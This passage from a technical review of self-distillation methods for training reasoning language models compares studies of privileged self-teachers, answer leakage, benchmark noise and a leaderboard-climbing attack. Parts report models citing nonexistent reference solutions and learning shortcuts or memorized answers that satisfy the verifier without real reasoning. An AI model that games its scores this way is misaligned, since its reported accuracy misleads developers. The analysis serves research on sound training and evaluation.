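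The advantage of each possible token v is

A(v) = log [P_T(v) / P_S(v)]

so a token gains probability if the feedback makes it more likely. An error message may reveal little about the answer, but a successful attempt contains it just as a reference solution does. If the attempt being scored was itself successful, it also goes into the self-teacher's prompt as the correct solution. The self-teacher can then copy it, which should make nearly every token more likely.

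On held-out science and tool-use problems, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's replies were less than a third as long. On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. The coding scores don't measure performance on new problems, because the models were trained on the same 131 problems, with feedback from a random half of the tests, and graded on the full set of tests.

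Unlike OPSD, SDPO lets the self-teacher change slowly as the policy improves. Two ways of doing this gave best scores of 49.3% and 50.6% on the coding problems, compared with 48.8% for a frozen self-teacher. A self-teacher that always had the policy's latest parameters reached only 36.1%, and training eventually diverged.

### Citing a solution that isn't there

The model that cited a nonexistent "reference solution" comes from *Self-Distilled RLVR*, in which Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems with images. During OPSD training, the self-teacher had full worked solutions from a much larger model. In the printed example, the habit of citing a reference solution affects the trained model's reasoning as well as its wording. The model assumes that a sample contains nine prices because the reference solution "uses 9 values". It then writes that the reference solution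 gives the answer "No", which contradicts the model's own calculation, and it starts to doubt that calculation.

Such references became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The divergence between the policy and the self-teacher fell briefly, then levelled off near its starting value. When Yang and colleagues used a larger teacher that saw only the problem, the divergence fell throughout training.

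The early peak may depend partly on the training settings. Yang and colleagues trained OPSD with a learning rate ten times GRPO's, following the original implementation. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked later, at step 50, and fell only from 43.9% to 41.1% by step 100.

### The information gap

Yang and colleagues explain the decline by splitting the OPSD loss in two. A problem can have several valid reference solutions, and the self-teacher's probabilities depend on which one it has read. Let P̄ be the average of these probabilities over the possible references. Then

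OPSD loss = KL(P̄ ‖ P_S) + I(next token; reference | problem, text so far)

The first term is the achievable part of the loss, which reaches zero if the policy P_S matches the average self-teacher P̄. The second is the mutual information between the self-teacher's next token and the reference, which training can't reduce because it doesn't depend on the policy. The proof splits log(P_T/P_S) into log(P_T/P̄) + log(P̄/P_S) and averages over references. The log(P_T/P̄) part becomes the mutual information, and the log(P̄/P_S) part becomes the policy's divergence from P̄.

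Suppose half of the references for the counting problem use 16 + 11 − 5 and half use 16 + 6. After "16 +", the self-teacher gives probability 0.9 to the number in its reference and 0.1 to the other. Averaged over the references, each number gets 0.5, and the policy minimizes its loss by matching that average. The remaining loss is 1 − H(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits.

For a particular reference r, the gradient of the loss also has two parts:

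g(r) = −Σ P̄(v) ∇ log P_S(v) − Σ [P_T(v | r) − P̄(v)] ∇ log P_S(v)

The first part moves the policy toward the average self-teacher, and the second moves it toward what is specific to this reference. If the policy already gives 0.5 to each number, a self-teacher with the first reference raises the logit of "11" by 0.4 (times the learning rate), and a self-teacher with the second reference lowers it by the same amount. These changes average to zero, so the expected gradient is the same as if the policy were learning from P̄ directly.

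Yang and colleagues argue that the second part still causes damage. Early in training, the policy is far from P̄ and learns mostly from the first part. Once the policy gets close, the second, reference-specific part dominates. Because training happens in small steps, the pushes from this part may not cancel exactly, and the model may start to associate problems with the specific references they came with.

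Yang and colleagues tested this explanation with two narrower versions of the loss. One used only the self-teacher's most probable token as the target, and the other compared the two models only on the policy's own most probable token. Leakage rose in both. It was worst with the self-teacher's top token, intermediate with the full vocabulary, and mildest with the policy's top token. They describe the full vocabulary as the widest channel for information about the reference. To explain why the self-teacher's top token leaked more, they add that it delivers the information in its most concentrated form.

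### What the theorem leaves unexplained

If the reference is just the number 22, the strict mutual information is zero, and the theorem predicts no gap. In principle, the policy could match the self-teacher exactly by giving 22 a probability near 1 before any counting. The result therefore requires Yang and colleagues' assumption that the policy is uncertain about the reference. Under that assumption, the size of the gap depends on what the model can work out, which changes during training.

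The achievable part of the loss can also be harmful. Suppose 17, 22, 27 and 32 seem equally likely to a policy, and the self-teacher states its answer at once. The gap is 2 bits. The average self-teacher, P̄, gives each number a probability of 0.25, so a policy that reduces the achievable loss to zero will name one of the four numbers without counting. It learns this shortcut by matching P̄, without the reference-specific part of the gradient.

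The same reasoning could account for the imaginary reference solutions. Suppose the self-teacher mentions "the reference solution" in one attempt out of ten, whichever solution it has read. The mutual information between the phrase and the solution is then zero, but a policy that matches the average self-teacher will still use the phrase one time in ten. The phrase may come from the prompt, since the template that Zhao and colleagues print uses "reference solution" twice.

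This explanation fits the length of the experiment better than learned associations between problems and references do. With 256 problems per step, 100 steps cover about 25,600 of the 123,000 training problems, so the policy had little chance to memorize the solution to any one of them. The explanation also fits the results for the losses that use only one token. If the self-teacher's most probable next word is "reference", with a probability of 0.6, using only its top token turns that 0.6 into a target of 1. Comparing the models only on the policy's top token does little to directly encourage a phrase the policy doesn't already favour. Trainers could test this explanation by calling the solution something else in the prompt, such as "worked example", and counting how often the trained model cites each phrase.

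### Letting the verifier choose the direction

Yang and colleagues' repair, RLSD, keeps the self-teacher but doesn't ask the policy to match it. The verifier decides whether each attempt becomes more or less likely, as in GRPO, and the self-teacher only adjusts how much each token's probability changes. For a token y_t in an attempt with advantage A, the weight is

w_t = P_T(y_t) / P_S(y_t) if A is positive, and P_S(y_t) / P_T(y_t) if A is negative

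In a correct attempt, tokens that the self-teacher favours get more credit. In a wrong attempt, tokens it disfavours get more blame. RLSD limits the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2 and mixes it with the ordinary advantage:

A_t = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × w_t]

The self-teacher is given only the final answer, so P_T/P_S is the ratio whose logarithm PACR uses to reward rising confidence. A correct number stated early can still earn extra credit as a result.

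After 200 training steps, the methods had these average scores on five benchmarks that combine images and reasoning:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.49% |
| OPSD | 52.49% |
| SDPO | 52.74% |
| GRPO and OPSD losses added together | 52.91% |
| GRPO | 53.86% |
| RLSD | 56.18% |

The gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small change. The mixing weight λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps, so the self-teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10% at the start and not at all in the last 150 steps. Small early changes can alter the course of training, but so can chance, and the scores come with no measure of variation between runs. Shuffling the self-teacher's weights among the tokens of each attempt would help show whether its judgments matter.

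The RLSD and OPSD runs being compared differ in more than the self-teacher's role. OPSD's self-teacher was given complete solutions, while RLSD's was given only answers, and the learning rates differed by a factor of ten.

### Is RLSD immune to leakage?

Yang and colleagues say that under RLSD, patterns in the privileged information cannot mathematically affect the direction of the update. Their first reason is that the weights are always positive, so the self-teacher can never turn reinforcement of a token into a penalty or the reverse. Their second is that RLSD updates only tokens that the policy wrote without seeing the answer.

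Both properties hold, but they don't establish the claim. The model's parameters move by the sum of all the token updates, and changing the sizes of individual updates can change the direction of that sum. For example, if two tokens have perpendicular updates of equal size, multiplying one by 1.1 and the other by 0.9 turns the combined update by almost 6 degrees.

The change can also create a preference that the verifier doesn't support. Suppose the policy opens half of its attempts with "Clearly" and half with "Let me check", and each opening leads to a correct answer half the time. The self-teacher has the answer and strongly prefers "Clearly". With λ at 0.5, the openings receive these advantages:

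| Opening | Correct attempt | Wrong attempt | RLSD average | GRPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clearly" | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 | 0 |
| "Let me check" | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

RLSD makes "Clearly" more common even though the word has no effect on success. No update has the wrong sign, but the policy still learns a preference from a self-teacher that has seen the answer. The guarantee for critics doesn't apply, because the weight depends on the token the policy chose.

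RLSD's leak is small because the self-teacher's influence is limited and ends after 50 steps, and because RLSD can't reinforce a phrase that the policy never writes. A model trained with RLSD should therefore be much less likely than one trained with OPSD to refer to an imaginary solution. Yang and colleagues counted such references for OPSD and its two variants but report no count for RLSD.

### Reversing the self-teacher

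Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* that the usual training signal has the wrong sign for hard mathematics. They took attempts at AIME 2025 problems and compared the probabilities that the policy and the self-teacher, which sees the solution, gave each token. Seeing the solution made words such as "Given", "Assign" and "holds" more likely, and words such as "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" less likely. A policy that is still searching for a solution needs to look for other approaches, even though a self-teacher that has the solution does not. Robert and Qader describe three other studies that found related effects, including less expression of uncertainty and fewer points at which the reasoning could change direction.

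Hübotter and colleagues interpret shorter replies as a benefit. They print two answers to a chemistry question with the options 1.32, 1.85, 2.61 and 3.76. The GRPO model uses 5,549 tokens, writes "Wait" 25 times and gets the answer wrong. The SDPO model correctly chooses 2.61 in 764 tokens, but in the printed part of its reply it only asserts that the value typically falls between 2.0 and 3.0, a range that contains just one of the options. The reply could reflect knowledge of chemistry or a habit of justifying a guess. SDPO's higher science scores suggest that much of the text it leaves out is unnecessary for science questions, but competition problems may require more searching.

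Anti-Self-Distillation (AntiSD) pushes the policy away from the self-teacher while the verifier continues to reward correct answers. The advantage of a token is

A_t = A − (λ/2) × log [(1 + P_T/P_S) / 2]

with λ = 0.5. A token that the solution makes 20 times more likely loses 0.59, and one that it makes 20 times less likely gains 0.16. The gain can never exceed 0.17, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate training, but the loss has no limit. AntiSD switches the extra term off when the self-teacher's median entropy falls below 93% of its initial level, and back on once it recovers.

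Shen and colleagues trained five models on mathematics and averaged their scores over five benchmarks. In this comparison, ordinary self-distillation means GRPO plus a term that pulls the policy toward the self-teacher. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best average:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Ordinary self-distillation | AntiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 65.7% |
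| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.6% | 51.3% | 45.9% | 62.8% |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 40.4% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Olmo3-7B-Think | 62.0% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 66.8% |

AntiSD also reached GRPO's best average in a tenth to a half as many steps. On two programming benchmarks, it beat GRPO by 1.2 and 2.3 points. When Shen and colleagues used AntiSD to further train a Qwen3-8B model that had finished GRPO training, the model's average rose from 57.4% to 65.0% within 30 steps.

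### What makes the reversal work?

Shen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the change of sign, but AntiSD also replaces the plain log-ratio with the bounded formula. When the sign was reversed but the plain log-ratio was kept, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.5%, below GRPO's 51.3%. The Qwen3-8B row for this version is probably an error, because it repeats every score from ordinary self-distillation and even the step of the best checkpoint. Testing the bounded formula with its original sign would help separate the effects of the two changes.

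The wording of the self-teacher's prompt may also matter. The prompt presents a verified solution under the heading "Your previous attempt" and, if the attempt being scored was wrong, follows it with "Previous assessment: Your answer is incorrect." Shen and colleagues intend the assessment to describe the attempt that comes next, but a model could easily apply it to the verified solution and move away from correct steps. Imitating the self-teacher would then be harmful, and reversing its signal would help for a reason unrelated to deliberation. SDPO's template avoids the ambiguity by labelling the solution as correct. Repeating the comparison with that label would show how much of the effect remains.

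The method seems to need information from the solution. When Shen and colleagues removed the self-teacher and used only the policy's own probabilities, training collapsed within about 70 steps on all three models they tried. Without the entropy switch, both Qwen models learned faster at first but collapsed around step 90, while the Olmo model completed training.

AntiSD therefore still depends on the answer. Shen and colleagues claim that the log-ratios can't change which policy is best, because they add up to a difference in potential, as in reward shaping. But the reward-shaping theorem requires the final potential to be zero, and here it is the log-probability of the solution given the finished attempt, which varies between attempts. The bounded formula also doesn't add up to a difference in potential.

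The reversed signal can also penalize good reasoning. In the counting problem, the solution makes the "−" after "16 + 11" more likely, so AntiSD reduces the credit for the step that the policy needs to learn. "Wait" earns a bonus whether or not the policy then checks anything. The gains on held-out problems show that the policies learned more than just adding hesitant words, but a developer using AntiSD should still check how often the policy corrects a mistake after writing them.

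## What a teacher's access to the solution passes on

A self-teacher is supposed to differ from the policy only in having a solution in its prompt. When training changes the policy, the cause may be the solution's content or its effect on how the self-teacher writes. Even a worked solution to a different problem has this second effect. It sets an example of style and length, and a model that has just read a finished argument may be less likely to try alternatives. In 2026, several groups tried to separate these effects by keeping the training method fixed and changing what the self-teacher reads.

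### Solutions to other problems

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, replaced the reference solution with a different problem and its solution. A self-teacher scoring an attempt at the counting problem might have read a worked geometry problem, with a note saying that it was not a hint. These are average accuracies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a similar competition:

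| Model | Before training | Correct solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long block of reasoning before replying. The smallest model probably starts highest because it was the only one tested in this mode.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026) got a similar result with Qwen3-8B in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Training on mathematics raised the model's average score from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher was given correct solutions, and to 67.6% when the teacher was given solutions to other problems. After training on science questions, the score stayed within a point of the original 52.8% in both cases.

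A policy can therefore improve without a teacher that knows the answer to its problem. The text in the teacher's prompt still matters, as Ichihara and colleagues found when they tried other material with the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Added to the self-teacher's prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| The correct final answer | 15.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
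| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |

### A cap that reverses the lesson

In the first row of that table, accuracy fell from 18.7% to 0.8%. This is strange because two copies of a model given the same problem in the same mode should produce the same probabilities, so training should change nothing.

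A possible explanation lies in the cap that Zhao and colleagues put on how much each vocabulary entry can add to the loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, show that the cap can push the policy away from its teacher. In the earlier example, the policy has written "16 + 11" and gives 0.8 to "=" and 0.2 to "−", while the self-teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The two tokens contribute these amounts to the loss:

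- "−" contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.35
- "=" contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ −0.21

The cap replaces the 1.35 with a constant, which has no gradient. Only the term for "=" can still change, and it falls as the policy gives "=" more probability. He and colleagues prove that this amounts to imitating a different target:

r(v) = Q × p(v) for capped tokens, and q(v) + Q × p(v) for the rest

Here p is the policy's probability, q is the teacher's, and Q is the teacher's total probability on capped tokens. The target for "=" is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to write the wrong token.

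A high cap has this effect only where the two models disagree strongly. A cap as low as the 0.0000001 that He and colleagues used applies to almost any token the teacher prefers. Suppose the policy gives two tokens 0.501 and 0.499, and the teacher gives each 0.5. Without the cap, training would lower the first token's logit in proportion to 0.001. With it, the first token's target is about 0.75, so training raises that logit in proportion to 0.25. Rounding errors could then start a runaway, which would explain the collapse to 0.8% if Ichihara and colleagues used a similarly low cap.

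The experiments by He and colleagues fit this analysis. Without a cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved closer to its teacher, its replies shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With the cap, Qwen3-8B moved away from its teacher, its replies grew from 5,800 to 13,200 tokens, and its score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

He and colleagues then deliberately reversed the teacher's signal, much as AntiSD does. Qwen3-8B reached 62.9% with correct solutions in the teacher's prompt and 71.5% with solutions to other problems. At this strength, the replies kept growing until they all hit the length limit, and the scores fell to zero. A weaker reversal peaked at 73.3%.

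They conclude that privileged teachers are "thinking switches" rather than sources of knowledge. The same 8-billion-parameter model scores about 76% on AIME 2024 with its built-in thinking mode on, so the training may mostly have restored behaviour the model already had.

This account also changes what we can conclude from the swapped solutions. Shrestha and Tessier used the same tiny cap in the runs where other problems' solutions beat the correct ones. If training pushes the policy away from the teacher, a correct solution could do harm by marking the right steps as ones to avoid, and an unrelated solution would do this less often. These experiments show that a policy can improve without the right solution, but they provide much less evidence about what a policy learns when it does imitate a teacher that has one.

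### A thinking teacher

Another difference between teacher and policy in the original version of OPSD was that the teacher scored tokens in thinking mode, while the policy wrote its attempts with thinking switched off.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) varied thinking mode and the teacher's access to the solution separately, with three training runs per setting and a cap of 0.05. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models made their largest lasting gains when the teacher used thinking mode and the policy did not use it in training or in the tests. The teacher did not need to see the solution to produce these gains. After 100 steps, policies whose teacher saw only the problem scored higher than those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three model sizes, though the 1.4-point difference could be chance. Qiu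 and Agarwal call training a non-thinking policy with a thinking teacher "reasoning arbitrage", because the policy learns to do without thinking mode some of what the same model already does with it.

The teacher could use the solution. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 12 attempts, its accuracy in thinking mode was 1% with the problem alone, 2% with another problem's solution and 64% with the right one. But when the teachers were given the right solution and a partial attempt that contained an error, they recognized the attempt as wrong only 13% to 26% of the time.

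The token scores have a similar weakness in programming. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined the positions in each program where the self-teacher disagreed most with the policy. Between 45% and 71% of these positions were unrelated to the program's logic, and many were in comments. Only 1% to 9% were the main cause of the failure.

Shrestha and Tessier tested nearly the same arrangement as Qiu and Agarwal, and their results partly disagree. With a thinking teacher and Qwen3-8B, the solution made little difference (59.4% with it and 60.3% without). With Qwen3-4B, the solution helped on all three competitions, whereas Qiu and Agarwal found a 15-point disadvantage at that size. These findings conflict, because both pairs of runs used the same model, thinking modes and limit on attempt length, and the caps were almost equal.

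The two studies used different training problems and numbers of steps. The stopping point could matter a great deal, because Qiu and Agarwal's solution-trained policies were ahead by one to two points at step 20 before falling behind. Qiu and Agarwal's result deserves more weight for now, since Shrestha and Tessier trained each version only once.

### Gains that need the right solution

The clearest evidence that content can help comes from Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*. They prepared six kinds of reference for each of 5,319 problems, ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with a thinking teacher and short attempts written without thinking, and tested it in thinking mode on 384 new problems:

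| Teacher's reference | Gain after 100 steps, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 |
| Correct answer | 2.4 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 |
| Full reasoning trace | 2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain came without a reference. The polished solution beat no reference by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for tests of six kinds of reference. Still, accuracy fell by 2.0 points when Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution with one of similar length from another problem, and by 2.2 points when they swapped a list of key steps. With SmolLM3-3B, a model outside the Qwen family, the full trace added 2.0 points over no reference at step 50.

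Ichihara and colleagues found no such harm when they swapped solutions for Qwen3-1.7B. The two results conflict, but both swaps used single training runs, and the tests and prompts differed. Ichihara and colleagues told the teacher that the example came from another problem, which may have kept it from applying the wrong answer.

Qiu and Agarwal found a larger benefit when they changed how the teacher uses the solution. They tested Purified OPSD, which discounts what a model would predict from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the predictions of a model that sees only the problem. The teacher and policy both used thinking mode. After 100 steps, the three Qwen models scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting scores with ordinary OPSD and 0.7 to 1.9 points above them with Purified OPSD. OLMo-3-7B-Think started at 55.8% and ended at 52.4% with ordinary OPSD and 58.5% with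 Purified OPSD.

Without a solution, the teacher and policy would have been identical here and nothing would have changed, so the thinking mode can't explain these gains. It would still be useful to test a purified target built from another problem's solution, to see whether the method needs the solution to the same problem or just any worked example.

### Losses in thinking models

OPSD is most harmful when the policy writes its training attempts in thinking mode. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models this way, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse on the three competitions. The average score fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, a relative loss of 17%, and from 61.2% to 60.4% for OLMo-7B-Think.

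These losses are consistent with the gains in the earlier experiments, which trained on attempts written without thinking. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off during training and on for the tests, Qwen3-4B scored about the same as before training (59.0%, compared with 59.1%). In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, switching to long thinking attempts while keeping the same references turned gains into losses in both model families.

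Short training attempts alone do not explain why solutions lowered the score. Kaur and colleagues limited these attempts to 4,096 tokens, while test replies could run to 38,912. Under that limit, a Qwen3-8B teacher that saw only the problems raised Qwen3-1.7B to 39.2%. Adding solutions to the teacher's prompt lowered the result to 35.0%. Solutions also made a larger teacher less useful in a study by He and colleagues. Their policy averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks when the teacher saw only the problem and 51.2% when it saw the solution.

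Kaur and colleagues trace the losses to points where the reasoning could go in several directions. They call a position a fork if no next token has a probability above 25%. In Qwen3-4B's thinking attempts, adding the full solution to the teacher's prompt reduced the median share of positions that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. It also turned the teacher's support for words such as "wait" into a penalty, and the trained models checked their work and backtracked less often. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, and they fell behind only when the limit allowed a long search.

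The suppression of words that signal reconsideration may be more a symptom than a cause. When Zhang and colleagues reduced or removed the loss on these words, the policy used them about as often as before and was no more accurate. However, they tested this on short attempts written without thinking, where there was no damage to repair.

It is also unclear how much of the harm depends on the solution's content. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, final answers alone did less damage than full solutions, but full solutions are longer as well as more informative. For attempts written without thinking, He and colleagues compared how correct and unrelated solutions shift a model's probabilities. Among tokens that both kinds of solution shifted noticeably, more than 91% moved in the same direction. The most affected words were nearly the same and included "maybe" and "wait", but their average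 shift was 0.44 with correct solutions and 0.27 with unrelated ones. This suggests that any worked solution discourages exploration and that a correct one does so more strongly.

*Privileged, but Biased* (Harne, Karkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution's content a larger role. Qiu and Agarwal describe it as finding that the teacher's targets can be pulled toward the supplied solution instead of toward correctness. That pull would depend on the solution's content, because an unrelated solution would not favour one correct route over another.

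### Answers, hints and full solutions

If a full solution ties the teacher to one derivation, a vaguer reference might work better. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, had a larger model reduce each solution to three kinds of hint. On the counting problem, the strategy might be "use inclusion–exclusion", the framing "count a union of overlapping sets", and the category "number theory, divisibility". The table gives average accuracy on three competitions, using the best checkpoint for each:

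| Teacher sees | Average length in tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The full solution worked best only for the smallest model. Tian and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher may need the steps spelled out, while a stronger one can reconstruct them and does better with more freedom. In three repeated runs, the category beat the full solution by an average of 1.0 point at 4 billion parameters and 0.5 at 8 billion.

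Tian and colleagues found that 18 tokens naming a topic can replace a whole solution. But their teacher had thinking on and their policy had it off, and other groups got large gains in that arrangement with no reference at all. The topic may therefore contribute very little. Training a policy whose teacher saw only the problem would test this.

*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that, with its own training method, the choice of reference made little difference. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.0% when the reference was a correct solution and its answer, 63.6% when it was the answer alone, and 63.6% when it was the answer and possibly faulty reasoning.

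*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information for agents on three benchmarks. How much the information helped the teacher solve a task did not reliably predict how much the policy would improve. A better predictor was whether it made the teacher disagree with the policy specifically at the steps where the policy went wrong. Fixed information could become redundant as training went on, and it encouraged overfitting on small datasets.

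### Thirty questions and one model family

Many of these differences are small compared with the noise in the tests. Robert and Qader point out that AIME has only thirty questions a year, so one question is worth more than three points, and two sets of sampled answers from the same model can differ by as much as fifteen points. Averaging 12 answers per question reduces this noise, but the best gain over the full solution for Qwen3-4B in the table above, 1.4 points across the three competitions, is only 15 more correct answers out of 1,080. Choosing the best of eight checkpoints by test score adds to the uncertainty.

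Contamination is another problem, because some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 questions from memory. Qwen models also improve on these tests when trained with random rewards, but Robert and Qader say Llama and OLMo models do not. This matters especially for the swapped solutions, because an unrelated solution is close to a random training signal. If a Qwen model improves with one, the gain may be due more to Qwen than to the self-teacher.

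Robert and Qader ask for four checks:

- a comparison with empty or random privileged information
- a comparison at equal computing cost
- tests on both older and newer problems
- a repetition outside the Qwen family

Qiu and Agarwal come closest, with teachers that saw only the problem, competitions from 2026, and an OLMo model.

### What would count as an answer leak

An answer has leaked only if the behaviour the policy learned depends on that answer, so a leak isn't necessarily the reason a policy gets worse under a teacher that sees the solution. To check for a leak, trainers need at least three runs that differ only in whether the teacher sees the correct solution, another problem's solution, or no solution.

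In Zhang and colleagues' results for polished solutions, accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference, by 1.6 with another problem's solution, and by about 3.6 with the correct solution in the matching run. About half of the gain thus came from the thinking teacher and nearly all the rest from the correct solution's content, while the presence of a solution contributed nothing by itself.

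The same subtraction works for drops in performance. If giving the teacher another problem's solution does as much damage as giving it the right one, the answer isn't the cause, and trainers should look at the thinking modes, the loss function or the prompt instead of hiding or shortening the answer. Ichihara and colleagues saw policies deteriorate during longer training with unrelated solutions, so at least some of the late decline under self-teachers isn't caused by a leak.

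In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), some policies cited a solution they had never seen. Even this is weak evidence of a leak, because a teacher with an unrelated solution could have passed on the same wording.

Qiu and Agarwal report a pattern that looks more like a leak. With thinking on for both models, training for 16 passes over a small set of problems with teachers that saw the solutions raised accuracy on those problems by 2.8 to 7.4 points. In separate runs with the same thinking modes, a single pass over a larger set lowered accuracy on new problems. The policies may have learned answers instead of methods, although ordinary memorization or the difference in training data could also explain this pattern.

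He and colleagues found a more direct sign that the answer affects the signal. When they gave the teacher only a final answer, it became more likely to end the text after attempts that had reached that answer and less likely after attempts that had not. When they reversed the teacher's signal, replies grew from 3,900 tokens to the length limit with matching answers and shrank to about 3 tokens with mismatched ones. In ordinary training, such a teacher would train the policy to stop after a right answer and continue after a wrong one. The policy could do this on new problems by learning to check its work, but on problems it sees repeatedly it could simply memorize which answers to stop at.

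## How repeated scoring builds up information about the answer

A policy can memorize an answer that no prompt, teacher or worked solution gave it, because every score reveals something about the answer. How quickly this information builds up depends on how much each score reveals and how often the trainers score attempts at the same problem.

### Information per score

The answer to the counting problem must be one of the 100 whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose someone who can't do the counting guesses instead, and a check reports only whether each guess is too high. Guessing near the middle of the remaining range roughly halves it each time:

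| Guess | Reply | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Too high | 0–49 |
| 25 | Too high | 0–24 |
| 12 | Not too high | 12–24 |
| 18 | Not too high | 18–24 |
| 21 | Not too high | 21–24 |
| 23 | Too high | 21–22 |
| 22 | Not too high | 22 |

If each reply halves the remaining possibilities, seven replies are enough to identify any of 100 numbers, because seven halvings can separate 128 possibilities. With a check that reports only whether a guess is correct, finding the number may take 99 guesses, because each wrong guess rules out only one number.

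Picking out one of 100 equally likely numbers takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. The first "too high" reply supplies 1 bit, and the first "correct or not" reply supplies 0.08 bits on average. A score with L possible values supplies at most log₂ L bits, so a single finely graded score can reveal the full answer. For example, if a policy assigns a different probability to each of the 100 numbers, and the score is the probability of the gold answer, only one number matches the score. Written feedback can also reveal more than a verdict. In an example about guessing how a coin behaves, *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) notes that "too optimistic" can rule out many more hypotheses than "miss".

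Training updates carry the same information into the policy's parameters, even though the policy doesn't read its scores or plan a search. If the policy guesses evenly among the 100 numbers, a group of eight rollouts contains a 22 only 7.7% of the time, and the other groups provide no signal. If the reward were closeness to 22, nearly every group would push the guesses in the right direction. Dense rewards speed up learning for this reason, but here the policy would arrive at 22 without learning to count. Repetition has a similar effect even with plain verdicts. In the small test where a critic with the answer caused earlier overfitting, the policy made about 1,050 attempts per problem, ten times the 99 guesses needed here.

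Trainers also get information from the verifier when they use its feedback to choose among finished models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates this way conveys at most log₂ N bits, so picking the best of eight checkpoints conveys at most three. This bound doesn't limit how much the score can improve, because one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

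### Scores that reveal a hidden test set

Statisticians have studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predicted labels for a test set and see only their score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that climbs the public leaderboard without looking at the data. For yes-or-no labels, it works as follows:

1. Submit k random lists of labels.
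2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each label, take a majority vote among the lists that are left.

With 4,000 hidden labels, a random list typically scores within 0.8 percentage points of 50%, and the lists that survive step 2 average about 50.6%. Each surviving list is only slightly better than chance, but the vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the combined list should score about 61%. Its advantage over chance grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the public leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but only about 50% on the rest.

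Their defence, the Ladder, releases less information. It compares each submission's error rate with the best so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step η, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best.

The error rate can fall by η only about 1/η times, so a short record describes everything the participant has learned. At η = 0.05, the replies to 1,000 submissions fit into about 360 bits. An ordinary leaderboard could give up to 12 bits per submission, or 12,000 in total, which is more than the 4,000 needed to write down all the labels. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n labels, the best error rate shown is very likely to differ from the true best by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions hardly matters. For 4,000 labels and η = 0.05, the argument guarantees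 only that this difference is below about 0.23. Against the attack, a version that sets its own step size did far better, with no more bias than k random lists would produce by luck.

The guarantee assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

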